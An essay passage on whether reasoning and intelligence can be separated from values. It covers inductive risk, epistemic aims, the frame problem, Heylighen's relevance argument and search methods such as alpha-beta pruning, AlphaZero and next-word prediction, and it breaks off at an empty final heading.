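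Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that values enter the testing too. Scientists accept or reject hypotheses that evidence never completely verifies, so they have to decide when the evidence is strong enough. Rudner thought this decision should depend on how bad a mistake would be. For example, we should want to be much surer that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is not defective. Philosophers now call this the argument from inductive risk.

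The formula below isn't in Rudner's paper, but it follows from expected utility. If accepting a false hypothesis costs A and rejecting a true one costs R, we do best to accept the hypothesis when its probability is higher than

A / (A + R)

Suppose releasing a dangerous batch of the drug does 9 units of harm and throwing away a safe one does 1. The threshold for release is then 9 / (9 + 1), or 90%. If a batch is 80% likely to be safe, releasing it has an expected harm of 0.2 × 9 = 1.8, and throwing it away has an expected harm of 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. The manufacturer should throw it away, even though it is probably safe. If the harms were 999 and 1, the threshold would be 99.9%. For buckles, the two mistakes might be equally harmful, and the threshold would be 50%.

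Statisticians make a choice of this kind when they set a significance level, which limits how often they will reject a hypothesis that is true. Rudner quotes a textbook that says there is "nothing sacred" about the usual levels. He also wonders how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists wanted to be, before setting off the first atomic bomb, that it would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction.

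Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied that scientists can report how probable each hypothesis is, instead of accepting or rejecting it, and leave the decision to whoever has to act. If a laboratory reports that a batch is 97% likely to be safe, a hospital can turn it down while a factory uses it to test glassware, whereas no single threshold for accepting the batch would suit both.

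Rudner had tried to answer this in advance. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 97% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 97%, and so has still made a value judgement. This is not convincing, because a scientist can be 97% confident of something without accepting a further claim about her confidence, just as a thermometer can read 20 degrees without a second thermometer to confirm it.

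Two later replies are better. Steele's *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* defends Rudner's conclusion by looking at how scientists have to report their results. Suppose a government wants its advisers to call an outcome "likely" only if its probability is at least 66%. An adviser whose estimate hovers between 64% and 68% has to decide whether to use the word, and a mistake in one direction may be worse for the public than a mistake in the other.

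Douglas's own answer, in a 2000 paper, is that scientists make risky choices long before they have a probability to report. She discusses experiments in which researchers fed dioxin, a toxic pollutant, to rats and then looked for tumours in slides of their livers. Pathologists who later examined the same slides counted different numbers of tumours. Counting borderline cases as tumours makes dioxin look more dangerous than leaving them out does. Any probability calculated from these counts depends on how the pathologist classified those cases.

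Jeffrey could say that the pathologist should report a probability for each slide ("60% likely to be a tumour") and pass those on as well. An ideal reasoner could do this for every judgement, but a real pathologist has hundreds of slides and has to treat some judgements as settled to get through them. Douglas's argument therefore holds for all real people and machines, because their time is limited, but it doesn't show that evidence and values are inseparable in principle. Douglas would let the harm of a mistake affect how much evidence we ask for, but she does not want values to count as evidence, so she would not accept our wish for dioxin to be safe as a reason to think that it is.

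The values here need not be moral ones. Rudner says that the importance of a mistake is ethical in the typical sense, and for a pharmacist it surely is. But a poisoner who tests the same batch also needs a threshold. If he wrongly concludes that it is harmless, he throws away a poison he could have used. If he wrongly concludes that it is lethal, his victim survives and may call the police. He can put those losses into the same formula. Accepting a hypothesis with some use in mind therefore requires weighing one mistake against the other, and the weights depend on the person's ends.

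### Gaining truth and avoiding error

The poisoner has something to lose because he is going to act on his belief. The American psychologist and philosopher William James found a similar trade-off in belief itself. In *The Will to Believe* (1896), he wrote that "Believe truth!" and "Shun error!" are different commands. Someone who cared only about avoiding error could believe nothing, while someone who cared only about gaining truths could believe everything, including contradictions. James was answering the mathematician W. K. Clifford, who held that it is always wrong to believe anything on insufficient evidence. James thought Clifford's rule came from a strong fear of being fooled, and that a person could reasonably fear missing a truth more.

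If you believe 100 unrelated claims, each 80% likely to be true, you can expect about 80 truths and 20 errors. If a truth scores 1 and an error scores −1, your expected total is 60, which is better than the zero you would get by suspending judgement. If an error scores −9 instead, the expected total is 80 − 180 = −100, and you should believe none of the claims. The evidence is the same in both cases, so it can't determine which scoring rule to use.

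Philosophers still disagree about what beliefs should aim at. *On The Priority Of Epistemic Rationality* (2010) lists several proposals: to believe every truth and nothing else, to have true beliefs and no false ones right now, or to maximise truth and minimise falsehood in a large body of beliefs over a long time. Some philosophers add aims such as knowledge or simplicity.

A reasoner who deals only in probabilities can avoid James's dilemma. Suppose we penalise her by the square of the difference between her stated probability and the truth, counting a true claim as 1 and a false one as 0. If she is 80% confident of a claim and says 0.8, her expected penalty is 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. Saying 1 would raise it to 0.2, and saying 0.5 would raise it to 0.25. She gets the lowest expected penalty by stating her actual confidence, and multiplying all the penalties by nine would not change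 that.

But she still needs a standard for how much the evidence should change her beliefs. Say a coin lands heads in eight of ten tosses. Someone who began by treating every possible weighting of the coin as equally likely should expect heads next time with a probability of 75%. Someone who began by assuming the coin was fair, and gave that assumption as much weight as 100 earlier tosses split evenly between heads and tails, should say about 53%. Both reason correctly from their starting assumptions, and the ten tosses don't determine which assumptions they should have started with. If we call such a standard a value, then even someone who only calculates probabilities has values, though nobody would call them moral.

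### Which truths are worth having?

There are also far too many truths for anyone to learn them all. A woman with a free afternoon could count the commas in her local newspaper or check whether the mole on her arm has grown. She would check the mole because she wants to stay alive, and the evidence about commas and moles doesn't explain that choice.

Rudner considered this argument and thought it too weak to show that science itself involves values. He reports that empiricists replied that choosing a problem comes before the scientific work and isn't part of it. One geologist may look for oil to get rich, and another may drill in the same valley to find water for a village. They have chosen different questions, but if they analyse the same core of rock, they should agree about what is in it.

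This reply is sound for any single question, but weaker for a whole picture of the world. A newspaper that investigates the finances of only one political party could print nothing false and still leave its readers with a badly distorted view of politics. Readers would need to ask how the editors choose their stories, but they can allow for those choices by ordinary reasoning about evidence, without sharing the editors' politics or having any politics themselves.

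### Does a rational believer have to want the truth?

If our interests determine which questions we ask, perhaps rational belief is just a means to what we want. W. V. Quine took a view like this when he called the theory of how we ought to form beliefs "the technology of truth-seeking". Brössel, Eder and Huber (2013), in *Evidential Support and Instrumental Rationality*, quote the remark as an example of treating epistemic rationality as a kind of instrumental rationality. On this view, evidence gives you a reason to believe something only because you have a goal that true beliefs serve. If this were right, and if reason couldn't criticise final ends, as instrumentalists claim, a person who didn't want the truth would have no reason to follow the evidence.

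Thomas Kelly argued against the view in a 2003 paper. In one of his cases, somebody tells you the ending of a film you haven't seen, though you would much rather not know it. You now have excellent evidence about the ending, and it would be irrational to doubt it merely because you didn't want to know. You also have no goal at all concerning many subjects, such as whether Bertrand Russell was left-handed. If you come across good evidence that he was, you still have a reason to believe it. But on a goal-based theory, you should have a reason only where you have a goal.

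An instrumentalist can say that everyone has a general interest in true beliefs, because almost any truth might turn out to be useful. This reply works well enough for the example of Russell's left hand, but not for the film, because the viewer definitely wants not to believe the truth about the ending and loses something by believing it. If reasons for belief came from her goals, we would have to weigh the spoiled evening against the general usefulness of truth before saying whether the evidence supported a belief about the ending, and nobody thinks we need to do this.

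Kopec (2018), in *A pluralistic account of epistemic rationality*, still defends the idea that epistemic rationality is practical rationality in the service of several epistemic goals. His view is easier to accept if a goal can serve as a standard without anyone having to hold it. When a father lets his small daughter take his queen at chess, he makes a bad move by the standards of chess, whatever his own goals are. Similarly, we could judge the film viewer's beliefs by the standard of truth even though she would prefer not to know the ending. But then her belief about the ending can be rational without her valuing the truth about it, so on this version her own ends are not what makes it rational.

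Kelly's argument supports separating rational belief from final ends, but it leaves belief subject to standards, because "follow the evidence" is itself a standard that a person can fail to meet.

### Are facts and values entangled?

The philosopher Hilary Putnam thought that standards like this rule out any sharp division between facts and values. In *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy* (2002), he argues that scientists rely on judgements of coherence, simplicity and plausibility, and that these are value judgements, though not ethical ones. His example is a theory of gravity that Alfred North Whitehead published in 1922, which fitted the known observations as well as Einstein's did. Physicists preferred Einstein's theory for about fifty years before anyone found evidence against Whitehead's, so they must have been using something besides the data.

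Putnam was building on Quine's dispute with the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, which Rudner had already used in 1953. Carnap held that scientists first make a practical decision about which language to use to describe the world, and then use that language to settle factual questions, such as whether there are black swans. Quine replied that the two steps differ only in degree, and that every scientific hypothesis is partly a choice of a convenient scheme. Rudner inferred that if choosing a language is a value judgement, so is accepting a hypothesis.

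Putnam's other argument concerns words such as "cruel". A historian who calls an emperor cruel both describes what he did and condemns him. Putnam thinks we can't divide the word into a neutral description ("caused a lot of pain") and an attitude ("and I disapprove"). A dentist may cause a lot of pain without being cruel, and a cruel remark may cause hardly any if its victim is too tough to mind. Putnam thinks every other neutral description will also fail to pick out the cruel cases, because only someone who understands the moral point of the word can see which cases belong together.

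A reasoner that can think about human affairs probably needs a grasp of moral concepts, but this does not give it moral motives. Someone can understand why people object to cruelty without objecting to it themselves. A blackmailer, for example, may be an excellent judge of which threats his victim would find cruel, and use that knowledge to choose the worst.

Putnam also allowed that we can usefully distinguish facts from values for particular purposes, but he denied that every judgement is either wholly factual or wholly evaluative. His claim that simplicity is a value is compatible with Maya's calculation, where separate numbers still represent her belief about the rain and her hopes for the party.

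### Issuing a flood warning

A program that tells a town council the chance of a flood each morning needs standards for belief. To turn rainfall records into a probability, it has to weigh a few wet weeks against decades of dry ones, and it may also need a preference for simpler models of the river. It doesn't need an interest in floods, because the council chose the question. As long as it reports only a probability, it also doesn't need to account for the damage a flood would do.

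Now the council asks the program to sound a siren. If a missed flood is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the program should sound the siren whenever the chance of a flood is above 1 / (1 + 19), or 5%. It can't find that ratio in its rainfall records, because the ratio depends on what the council wants. If the council wants to protect its residents, the ratio expresses a moral concern. But a saboteur who wanted the residents to stay in bed could tell the program that a false alarm is 19 times as bad as a missed flood. The siren would then stay silent until the chance of a flood reached 95%, even though the program's forecast would be just as accurate.

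## Why would reasoning without values become unmanageable?

The council chose the flood program's only question and its records. No one makes these choices for a woman crossing a strange city. She could notice and think about countless things, and almost all of them would waste her time. Heylighen argues that a reasoner without values could never sort through them. He defines values as systematic preferences, so his argument covers final ends and the estimates that guide a search as well as moral values.

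### How quickly the possibilities multiply

If a reasoner has b options at each of d steps, there are bᵈ possible sequences. This rapid growth in the number of sequences as steps are added is called the combinatorial explosion. Heylighen estimates that a chess player has about 30 possible moves at each turn and that a game has about 60 turns. On those figures, there are 900 ways to play two turns and about 590 trillion ways to play ten. For a whole game there are 30⁶⁰, or about 4 × 10⁸⁸, which is more than the number of particles in the universe.

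Even a computer a thousand times as fast can search only about two turns further ahead in the same time, because two extra turns multiply the number of sequences by 900.

Heylighen also calculates that a chatbot's 500-word answer, with each word drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000, could take 10,000⁵⁰⁰, or 10²⁰⁰⁰, forms. A program that had written out a billion of these every second since the Big Bang, in alphabetical order, would still be on answers whose first 490 words were all "a".

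The rules of chess define the legal moves, but a cook whose sauce is too thin has no complete list of options. She could add flour, boil the sauce down, serve it as soup, or do something unrelated, such as phone her sister. Heylighen concludes that in the real world the number of sequences that might matter is "effectively unbounded".

The explosion also makes real programs fail. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) reports a test that made block-stacking puzzles bigger in several ways at once. A conventional planning program failed at even the smallest sizes, though a language model solved far larger puzzles.

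Simon had built much of his work on limits like these since the 1950s. He used the term "bounded rationality" for sensible choice by someone with limited time, information and computing power. For example, a house buyer can't compare every house in the country, so she looks until she finds one that is good enough. Newell and Simon (1976) applied the idea to computers. They said that a program should try to generate the most likely solutions early, and that for a system with limited resources, intelligence consists in "making wise choices of what to do next". This view makes selection central to intelligence without specifying what makes a choice wise.

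### What an action leaves unchanged

The computer scientists John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes ran into a different problem in 1969, when they wanted computers to deduce the results of actions from facts written in logic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* explains it with two formulas. One gives an object's colour after someone paints it, and the other gives its position after someone moves it. Suppose someone paints a red object blue and then moves it from the house to the garden. A computer can deduce that the object is in the garden, but not that it is blue, because neither formula rules out the possibility that moving an object changes its colour.

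Programmers can add formulas, called frame axioms, stating that moving an object doesn't change its colour and that painting it doesn't change its position. But most actions leave most properties unchanged, so M actions and N properties require almost M × N axioms. The need for so many axioms was the original frame problem. A household robot with 100 actions and 1,000 properties to track would need nearly 100,000 of them, all stating obvious facts.

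It would be better to have a single rule that an action is assumed to change nothing unless there is evidence that it does. Classical logic can't express this rule, because adding a premise to it never invalidates an earlier conclusion. But if we learn that someone moved the blue object into a pot of red paint, we have to withdraw the conclusion that it is still blue. Researchers therefore invented logics in which new information can cancel a conclusion.

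These had troubles of their own. In 1987 Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott described a case in which someone loads a gun, waits a while, and fires it at a man. We expect the man to die. But a simple version of the new logic also allowed a story in which the gun somehow became unloaded during the wait and the man survived. Each story contains one exception to the rule that things stay as they are, so the rule gave no reason to prefer the first. Researchers found ways round this as well, and the encyclopedia article calls the narrow problem "more-or-less solved". (Machines can still be bad at the task. According to *ProRAC* (2025), language models that reason about actions make errors closely related to the frame problem.)

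So the narrow problem is no threat to intelligence without values. Heylighen means the wider problem that philosophers later gave the same name. Wheeler (2008), in *Cognition in Context*, defines it as the difficulty of explaining how "non-magical systems" can respond to what is relevant when relevance depends on context. This wider problem doesn't depend on its name, though Lormand (1998), in *Frame Problem*, may be right to complain that the objections philosophers now group under that name are only superficially related to the original.

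### Three robots and a bomb

Daniel Dennett's 1984 paper *Cognitive Wheels* introduced many philosophers to the wider problem with a story about three robots. The first, R1, has to rescue its spare battery from a room with a time bomb in it. The battery is on a wagon, so R1 pulls the wagon out of the room. The bomb is on the wagon too. R1 has this fact in its memory but has not worked out that moving the wagon will also move the bomb.

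The designers build a second robot, R1D1, which deduces the side effects of its plans. It proves that pulling the wagon out won't change the colour of the walls. The bomb goes off while it is proving that the wheels will turn more times than there are wheels on the wagon.

The third robot, R2D1, labels every implication as relevant or irrelevant so it can ignore the irrelevant ones. It sits outside the room without moving. When the designers shout at it to do something, it answers that it is busy ignoring thousands of irrelevant implications, and the bomb goes off again.

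R1 wrongly assumed that only what its plan mentioned would change. Dennett points out that researchers had proposed this assumption in 1971 to avoid writing endless frame axioms. A program that relies on it might plan to carry a plate of turkey to the table and expect the turkey to stay in the kitchen.

More knowledge wouldn't have saved R1D1. Dennett imagines that it has the correct probability for every effect of its actions. There is a 0.5 chance that the door will open inwards, a 0.999996 chance that the room will contain no live elephants, and a 0.997 chance that the bomb will stay on the wagon. Only the last of these matters much, and R1D1 still has to find it among all the others. Dennett therefore denies that the frame problem is just the old problem of predicting the future from the past, since a reasoner could have perfect predictions and still not find the one it needs in time.

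### How do you decide what to ignore?

R2D1 failed because deciding what is relevant is itself a search. If it had a billion facts in memory and took a thousandth of a second to judge whether each one was relevant, it would need more than eleven days to judge them all. To save time, it would need a rule for choosing which facts to judge, and then a way to tell whether that rule suits the situation.

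The encyclopedia article shows why one fixed rule can't determine what is relevant. When a robot takes a cup out of a cupboard, it matters that the cup can now go under the teapot if the robot is making tea, but that the shelf is now bare if it is cleaning the cupboard. The robot must therefore recognise its situation before it can tell what is relevant. But it can recognise the situation only from its relevant features, and which features are relevant depends on a wider situation. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus called this a "regress of contexts".

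Adding axioms about relevance to a logical system doesn't help either. Dennett quotes the computer scientist Marvin Minsky, who noted that every new axiom lets such a system prove more theorems but never stops it from proving the old ones. A robot with axioms about relevance will still prove that the walls keep their colour, and will then prove that this is irrelevant.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor called the frame problem "Hamlet's problem: when to stop thinking". He also argued that nobody can say in advance which facts might be relevant. A woman deciding whether to take an umbrella may have good reason to check the football fixtures as well as the weather, because on match days the buses are full and she would get wet walking home without one.

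Clever indexing can make a huge store of facts quick to search, but it does not explain how a reasoner could work out which facts bear on its problem. A search engine can find the pages that mention both "banana" and "mandolin" among several billion in a fraction of a second, without reading each one. According to the encyclopedia article, though, someone first had to choose those two words.

Another reply is that people don't solve the problem perfectly either. Dennett mentions people who carefully plan how to move a piano and still meet an obstacle they could have foreseen. A robot that sometimes overlooked a bomb could be as intelligent as we are. Fodor accepted that people have limits but thought this left the main question open, because even if we're entitled to ignore most facts, we still need to know which ones.

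A reasoner cannot settle every question of relevance by reasoning, because of the regress. Like Lewis Carroll's tortoise, it needs a disposition as well as premises. A regress of contexts stops once something selects what is relevant without deliberating first. In one of Heylighen's examples, an animal spits out a bitter berry without having to consider whether bitterness matters, because natural selection has favoured animals that reject bitter food. A machine could get a similar disposition from training or from a programmer.

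### Fear, fitness and relevance

The philosopher Ronald de Sousa proposed in 1987 that emotions do much of this selecting. When a hiker hears a growl, fear shifts her attention from lunch to the bushes, makes some questions urgent, such as how far away the car is, and leads her to draw conclusions that she would normally think hasty. She doesn't have to dismiss the other things she knows one by one.

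This proposal risks being circular. In *Relevance and emotion*, Wharton, Bonard and colleagues report that emotion researchers agree an event has to be relevant to someone before it stirs an emotion in her. If so, something picked out the growl as relevant before the hiker was afraid. De Sousa's proposal can still hold if a quick, crude alarm picks out growls and fear then guides the slower thinking, but in that case emotion isn't the first filter.

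Vervaeke, Lillicrap and Richards (2012), in *Relevance Realization and the Emerging Framework in Cognitive Science*, argue that the same difficulty arises throughout the study of the mind. "Relevance realization" is their name for the process by which an agent comes to attend to what matters and ignore the rest. In a lecture transcribed in Petersonsphere's *Ep. 31 Awakening from the Meaning Crisis*, Vervaeke says that there can be a scientific theory of how agents realize relevance, but not of relevance itself. He compares this to Darwin's theory of natural selection.

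Thick fur helps an animal in the Arctic but harms it in the desert, and no trait makes every animal fit everywhere. Darwin didn't need such a trait, because he explained how a population comes to fit its surroundings. In *Naturalizing relevance realization* (2024), Jaeger, Riedl, Vervaeke and colleagues similarly claim that nothing is relevant in every situation. They think organisms find what is relevant by constantly balancing competing strategies. For example, a bird feeding on a bush must weigh the berries it can see against a possibly better bush elsewhere. As the berries run out, the case for leaving gets stronger, and the bird can respond without first consulting a list of relevant facts.

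Jaeger and colleagues also argue that relevance depends on wanting. They write that if nothing is good or bad in your world, "you cannot realize what is relevant for you". They add that real wanting occurs only in living things, which must work to stay alive. In their view, an algorithm never faces the problem of relevance because it exists in a "small world", where someone has already defined every problem.

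Jaeger and colleagues' claim about wanting is plausible without their claim about life. When a driver enters a harbour as her destination in a route planner, a closed bridge on the way becomes relevant, but a closed museum does not. The planner isn't alive and wants nothing for itself. The researchers could say that the bridge is relevant only to the driver, but the planner still has to take the bridge into account, and it does.

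### Heylighen's argument, step by step

Heylighen draws on both the frame problem and Vervaeke's work. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. In any realistic situation, the number of possible sequences of actions and events grows exponentially with their length.
2. No physical system can examine all of these sequences.
3. So an intelligent agent has to select a few possibilities and ignore the rest without examining them.
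4. To act well, it has to select the relevant ones.
5. Possibilities are relevant because of their bearing on what is good or bad, so values function as relevance filters.
6. So an agent without values could not select well enough to act intelligently.
7. So intelligence cannot be separated from values.

Heylighen supports step 5 mostly with examples from living things. Our eyes pick out dangers and opportunities in a scene and largely ignore the background. A foul smell puts an animal off its food and also serves as a prediction that the food will make the animal ill. He infers that "prediction and valuation are inseparable" in practice.

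Heylighen also argues that search depends on values. Most heuristics, such as advice about chess openings, work only for a particular kind of problem. He says hill-climbing is about the only one that applies everywhere. In hill-climbing, a searcher keeps moving to whichever neighbouring option looks best and backs up at a dead end. A walker in fog can climb a hill this way if she can feel which way the ground slopes. In other kinds of search, Heylighen thinks only a value system can supply that sense of direction.

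He says that language models avoid the explosion in a similar way, by choosing a plausible next word based on everything before it. They learned what is plausible from human writing, which mixes knowledge with values.

### Three meanings of "unbounded"

The first two steps depend on there being too much to examine. When Heylighen calls the possibilities "effectively unbounded", he could mean any of three things:

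- **There are infinitely many possibilities.** R1D1 could prove that the wagon's wheels will turn fewer than 1,000 times, then fewer than 1,001 times, and so on for ever. Conscious Entities' *global workspace beats frame problem* (2010), a blog post, uses a similar example to argue that a robot's facts are infinite in number and not just very numerous. But an infinite set can be harmless. A driver could go round a roundabout any number of times on her way to the harbour, so there are infinitely many routes, and a route planner can still find the shortest without considering a second lap.
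- **There are finitely many possibilities, but too many to examine.** Chess and the 500-word answers are both like this. A computer with unlimited time could go through all 10²⁰⁰⁰ answers, but no computer will ever have that much time.
- **The thinking never stops.** This can happen even with very few options. A man with two job offers can go back and forth between them until both employers give up on him.

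A kitchen timer would solve the man's problem, because he could take whichever job he preferred when it rang. It would also have made R2D1 act before the bomb went off. But R2D1 might then have done something useless, since what it had found by then would depend on the order in which it considered the possibilities. As Newell and Simon said, a reasoner that can stop still needs to consider promising possibilities first.

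Heylighen's argument requires only that there are too many possibilities to examine, and his figures show this for the examples he gives. They don't show that each possibility must be examined separately, since the route planner could rule out all the roads beyond the inland town at once. But the route example supports step 3, because the planner ignored those roads without examining them.

### From selecting to valuing

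Step 5 needs the most support because it moves from the claim that selection is necessary to the claim that selection must be based on values. How much support it needs depends on what "values" means.

If a value is any systematic preference, step 5 is almost true by definition, because any rule that favours some possibilities over others is then a value. But the conclusion is then only that an intelligent agent needs some rule for choosing what to consider. Newell and Simon said nearly the same in 1976, and Bostrom, who describes intelligence as skill at prediction and planning, has no reason to deny it. If "values" means final ends or moral values, the conclusion is much more striking, but step 5 doesn't follow from a definition.

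The example of the robot at the cupboard gives some support for including ends. The robot meets the same cup and shelf whether it is making tea or cleaning, but different facts matter for each task. So what is relevant often depends on what the reasoner is trying to do. However, as with the bank robber's route planner, the task could be someone else's and needn't be moral.

An end isn't enough to solve the problem either. Dennett's three robots all had the clear end of saving the battery, and all three failed. A utility function that gave an explosion a score of −1,000 wouldn't have saved R1D1, which would still have been working through facts about walls and wheels when the bomb went off. It needed a quick way to get from its end to the fact about the bomb. Heylighen would agree, since he thinks a utility function kept apart from the rest of the mind brings the frame problem back. He wants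 values to act locally at every step, as the slope does for the walker in fog. His claim is about how to guide a search, and it leaves open which ends that guidance has to serve.

Selection is also possible without preference. A chess program could examine only ten moves chosen at random. It would play badly, so this doesn't refute step 5, but it shows that step 3 alone can't establish step 5. Heylighen has to rule out *good* methods of selection that don't depend on values.

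Heylighen's evidence from animals may show that evolution built perception and valuation together, but engineers don't have to copy evolution, so the evidence can't show on its own that a machine needs values to reason. Dennett's title refers to "cognitive wheels," his term for designs that might do what a mind does by means quite unlike a brain's. Wheels work extremely well, though hardly any living thing has them. A machine could likewise pick out what is relevant by a method that no animal uses. Heylighen would then have to show that this method was a value in a stronger sense than simply being whatever selects what is relevant.

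## Must the thing that limits a search be a value?

Heylighen claims that a reasoner can't pick out the relevant possibilities without values. One way to test this is to look at what determines which possibilities a program considers when it searches an enormous space. It could be a final end, an estimate that guides the search, a moral value or none of these.

### Looking four moves ahead

In a chess-like game where each player always has 30 legal moves, a program that looks four moves ahead, two for each side, faces 30⁴, or 810,000, possible end positions. The game will rarely be over by then, so the program scores each position by how promising it looks. It then works backwards, assuming that it will always choose the move with the highest score and its opponent the one with the lowest. This method, called minimax, finds the best first move as judged by those scores, but it has to examine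 all 810,000 positions.

Alpha-beta pruning gets the same answer as a full search with less work. Hsu's (2025) lecture slides, *Alpha-Beta Pruning*, give an example. A program has worked out that one move guarantees it a score of 15. It then starts on a second move and finds that one of the opponent's replies would hold it to 10. The second move is therefore worth at most 10, whatever the other replies lead to, so the program drops the move without checking them.

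The saving is greatest if the program always tries the best move first. Knuth and Moore (1975), in *An Analysis of Alpha-Beta Pruning*, analysed this ideal case. With b moves at each turn and an even number of turns d, the program examines

2 × b^(d/2) − 1

end positions, which for our game is 2 × 900 − 1 = 1,799. To see why, suppose the best first move is worth 15. To confirm that it can get 15, the program needs only one good move on each of its own turns, but it must check all 30 replies each time. That makes 1 × 30 × 1 × 30 = 900 positions. To confirm that it can't get more than 15, it must check all 30 of its own moves, but it needs only one good reply to each, which makes another 900. One position belongs to both groups.

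A program that already knew the best move wouldn't need to search. If it tries moves in a random order, it examines about 27,000 positions, according to a 1975 estimate that Hsu reports. In the worst order, it examines all 810,000. But real programs are good at guessing which move to try first. *Nearly Optimal Minimax Tree Search?* (Plaat, Schaeffer and colleagues, 1994) measured three tournament programs, for chess, checkers and Othello. When the programs cut a line short in positions they had searched deeply, the first move they tried was enough to do it more than 90% of the time. They guessed so well partly because they searched three moves ahead before they searched four, and began the deeper search with the move that had come out best.

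Alpha-beta pruning represents good and bad only through scores, which are estimates that guide the search and serve the goal of winning. But the method works with any scores. A programmer who reversed all the signs would have a program that searched for losing moves, and it could prune just as efficiently. If she gave all 810,000 positions the same score, the program would have no preferences and its search would be pointless, but the search would take no longer. Every comparison would be a tie, so the program would finish after 1,799 positions and report that any move will do.

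Following only the three most likely moves at each turn takes less computation, since it leaves 3⁴ = 81 end positions. "Most likely" could mean the moves that strong players have chosen most often in similar positions. Unlike alpha-beta pruning, this method can miss the best move. Players rarely give up a queen to force checkmate three turns later, so the program may never examine that move. Even if the top three moves include the best one 95% of the time, the program keeps the entire best sequence of four moves only about 81% of the time (0.95⁴).

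A program can rank moves by likelihood by counting how often each was played, without data on what the players wanted. The ranking is useful because most of the players wanted to win. If all the games came from parents letting their children win, the same counting would favour deliberate mistakes. The program still needs scores to choose among the 81 remaining positions, so prediction has replaced only part of the valuing.

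### How AlphaZero learned where to look

Nobody has to write the scores by hand. AlphaZero, a program from the AI laboratory DeepMind, learned its own by playing chess against itself, starting with no chess knowledge except the rules (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*).

AlphaZero's neural network takes in a position and produces a policy and a value. The policy is a probability for each legal move, which helps the program choose moves to examine. The value, v, is a forecast of the result, counting a win as +1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1. If the program would win 40% of its games from some position, draw 40% and lose 20%, v should be 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2.

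Before each move, AlphaZero follows many lines of play from the current position. At each step it prefers moves that have a high probability under the policy, that have led to positions with a high value, and that it hasn't yet tried often. It then plays one of the moves that it has visited most. After the game, training adjusts the network to reduce

(z − v)² − (π₁ log p₁ + π₂ log p₂ + …)

plus a small penalty that keeps the network's internal weights from growing too large. Here z is the actual result, p₁, p₂ and so on are the policy's probabilities for each move, and π₁, π₂ and so on are the shares of its visits that the search gave them. If v was 0.2 and AlphaZero went on to win, the squared error is 0.8², or 0.64, and training raises v for positions like that one. If the policy gave a move a probability of 10% but the search spent 60% of its visits on it, training raises the probability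 towards 60%.

AlphaZero's value function learned from the results of games, and its policy learned from the search, which the value function helped guide. Apart from the rules, AlphaZero's only information about what is good in chess was whether each game ended in a win, a draw or a loss.

Silver and colleagues had AlphaZero play 100 games against Stockfish, a world-champion program that used alpha-beta pruning and a scoring formula largely designed by people, with a minute for each move. AlphaZero won 28 games and drew the other 72. It searched about 80,000 positions a second, while Stockfish searched about 70 million, nearly 900 times as many. AlphaZero didn't necessarily do less calculation, because running a large neural network on one position takes far more arithmetic than applying Stockfish's formula, and the two programs ran on different hardware.

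AlphaZero illustrates Heylighen's claim that values must act at every step of a search. Its value function estimates how good a chess position is, which guides the search as the slope of the ground guides a walker in fog. AlphaZero learns this function in training. The same algorithm learned Go and shogi (Japanese chess), with a separate network for each game, and *Learning to Play*, a book on games and reinforcement learning, reports that no scientist had found successful heuristics for Go. If an engineer swapped the +1 for a win and the −1 for a loss, the same training should produce a program that is very good at losing, with a different policy and value function, and she wouldn't have to write either of them.

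Training can supply guidance for many objectives, but some are much harder to learn than others. A program that plays at random will sometimes win, so it has something to learn from. If it could earn points only by reaching one arrangement of pieces that almost never arises, nearly every game would score zero, and the value function would have almost no basis for rating one position above another.

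### One word at a time

A language model never examines Heylighen's 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible 500-word answers. It calculates a probability for each of the 10,000 words that could come first, picks one, adds it to the text, and does the same for the next word. By the end it has scored 500 × 10,000 = 5 million candidates. At a billion a second, that would take five thousandths of a second. (Real models use fragments of words, called tokens, and usually have a larger vocabulary, but this makes little difference to the argument.)

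The number is so small because the model picks each word before it computes the next, and never compares whole answers. As a result, it can miss a more probable sequence. Suppose word A has a probability of 0.6 and its most likely successor 0.3, while word B has a probability of 0.4 and its most likely successor 0.9. The pair that starts with B has a probability of 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, twice the 0.18 of the pair that starts with A, but a model that always takes the most likely next word will pick A. (Most chatbots pick partly at random, so they would sometimes pick B.) Models trained to reason at length can write a first attempt and then correct it, but they still write one word at a time.

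Heylighen thinks models can work this way because human writing mixes values with knowledge. But learning from human values doesn't reduce 10²⁰⁰⁰ candidates to 5 million. A model trained only on tide tables would also score 5 million, and so would one that gave every word the same probability, though it would write gibberish. What the model learned from people does explain the quality of the answer, which is the more important part of his claim.

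A next-word probability is a value on Heylighen's definition, because it is a systematic preference for some words over others. But in a model that has only learned to predict text, it is a forecast of what a writer would put next. The writer's values affect the forecast in the same way that a murderer's motives affect a detective's guess about where the murderer will go. A model trained on letters from swindlers would assign high probabilities to dishonest sentences. Companies usually train their chatbots further on which answers people rate highly, and the probabilities then also reflect what the raters liked.

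### Settling for good enough

A search also needs a way to stop. Simon proposed satisficing, which means setting a standard for what is good enough and taking the first option that meets it. His house buyer doesn't need to know anything about the houses she never visits.

Suppose a buyer rates houses from 0 to 100, with every score equally likely. If she takes the first one that scores at least 80, she will see five houses on average, and the one she buys will score 90 on average. If she waits for one that scores at least 95, she will see 20 on average, and the one she buys will score only 7.5 points higher on average.

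The best standard depends on how much she minds looking. Say she minds a viewing as much as losing 2 points on the house. If she has found one that scores 80, the next has a one-in-five chance of beating it, by 10 points on average, so the expected gain from another viewing is 2 points, just enough to make up for the viewing. She should therefore accept any house that scores 80 or more and keep looking until she finds one. If she minded a viewing only as much as losing half a point, the best standard would be 90.

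Simon didn't expect anyone to do this calculation, since few buyers know the range of scores in advance. He thought people adjust their standards as they go. If a buyer finds three houses that exceed her standard in the first week, she raises it, and if a month passes without one, she lowers it.

Satisficing does depend on final ends, at least indirectly, because the scores measure how well a house would serve her ends. But it doesn't require any particular ends, since a property speculator who meant to leave the house empty could use the same rule with different scores.

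### When is another thought worth having?

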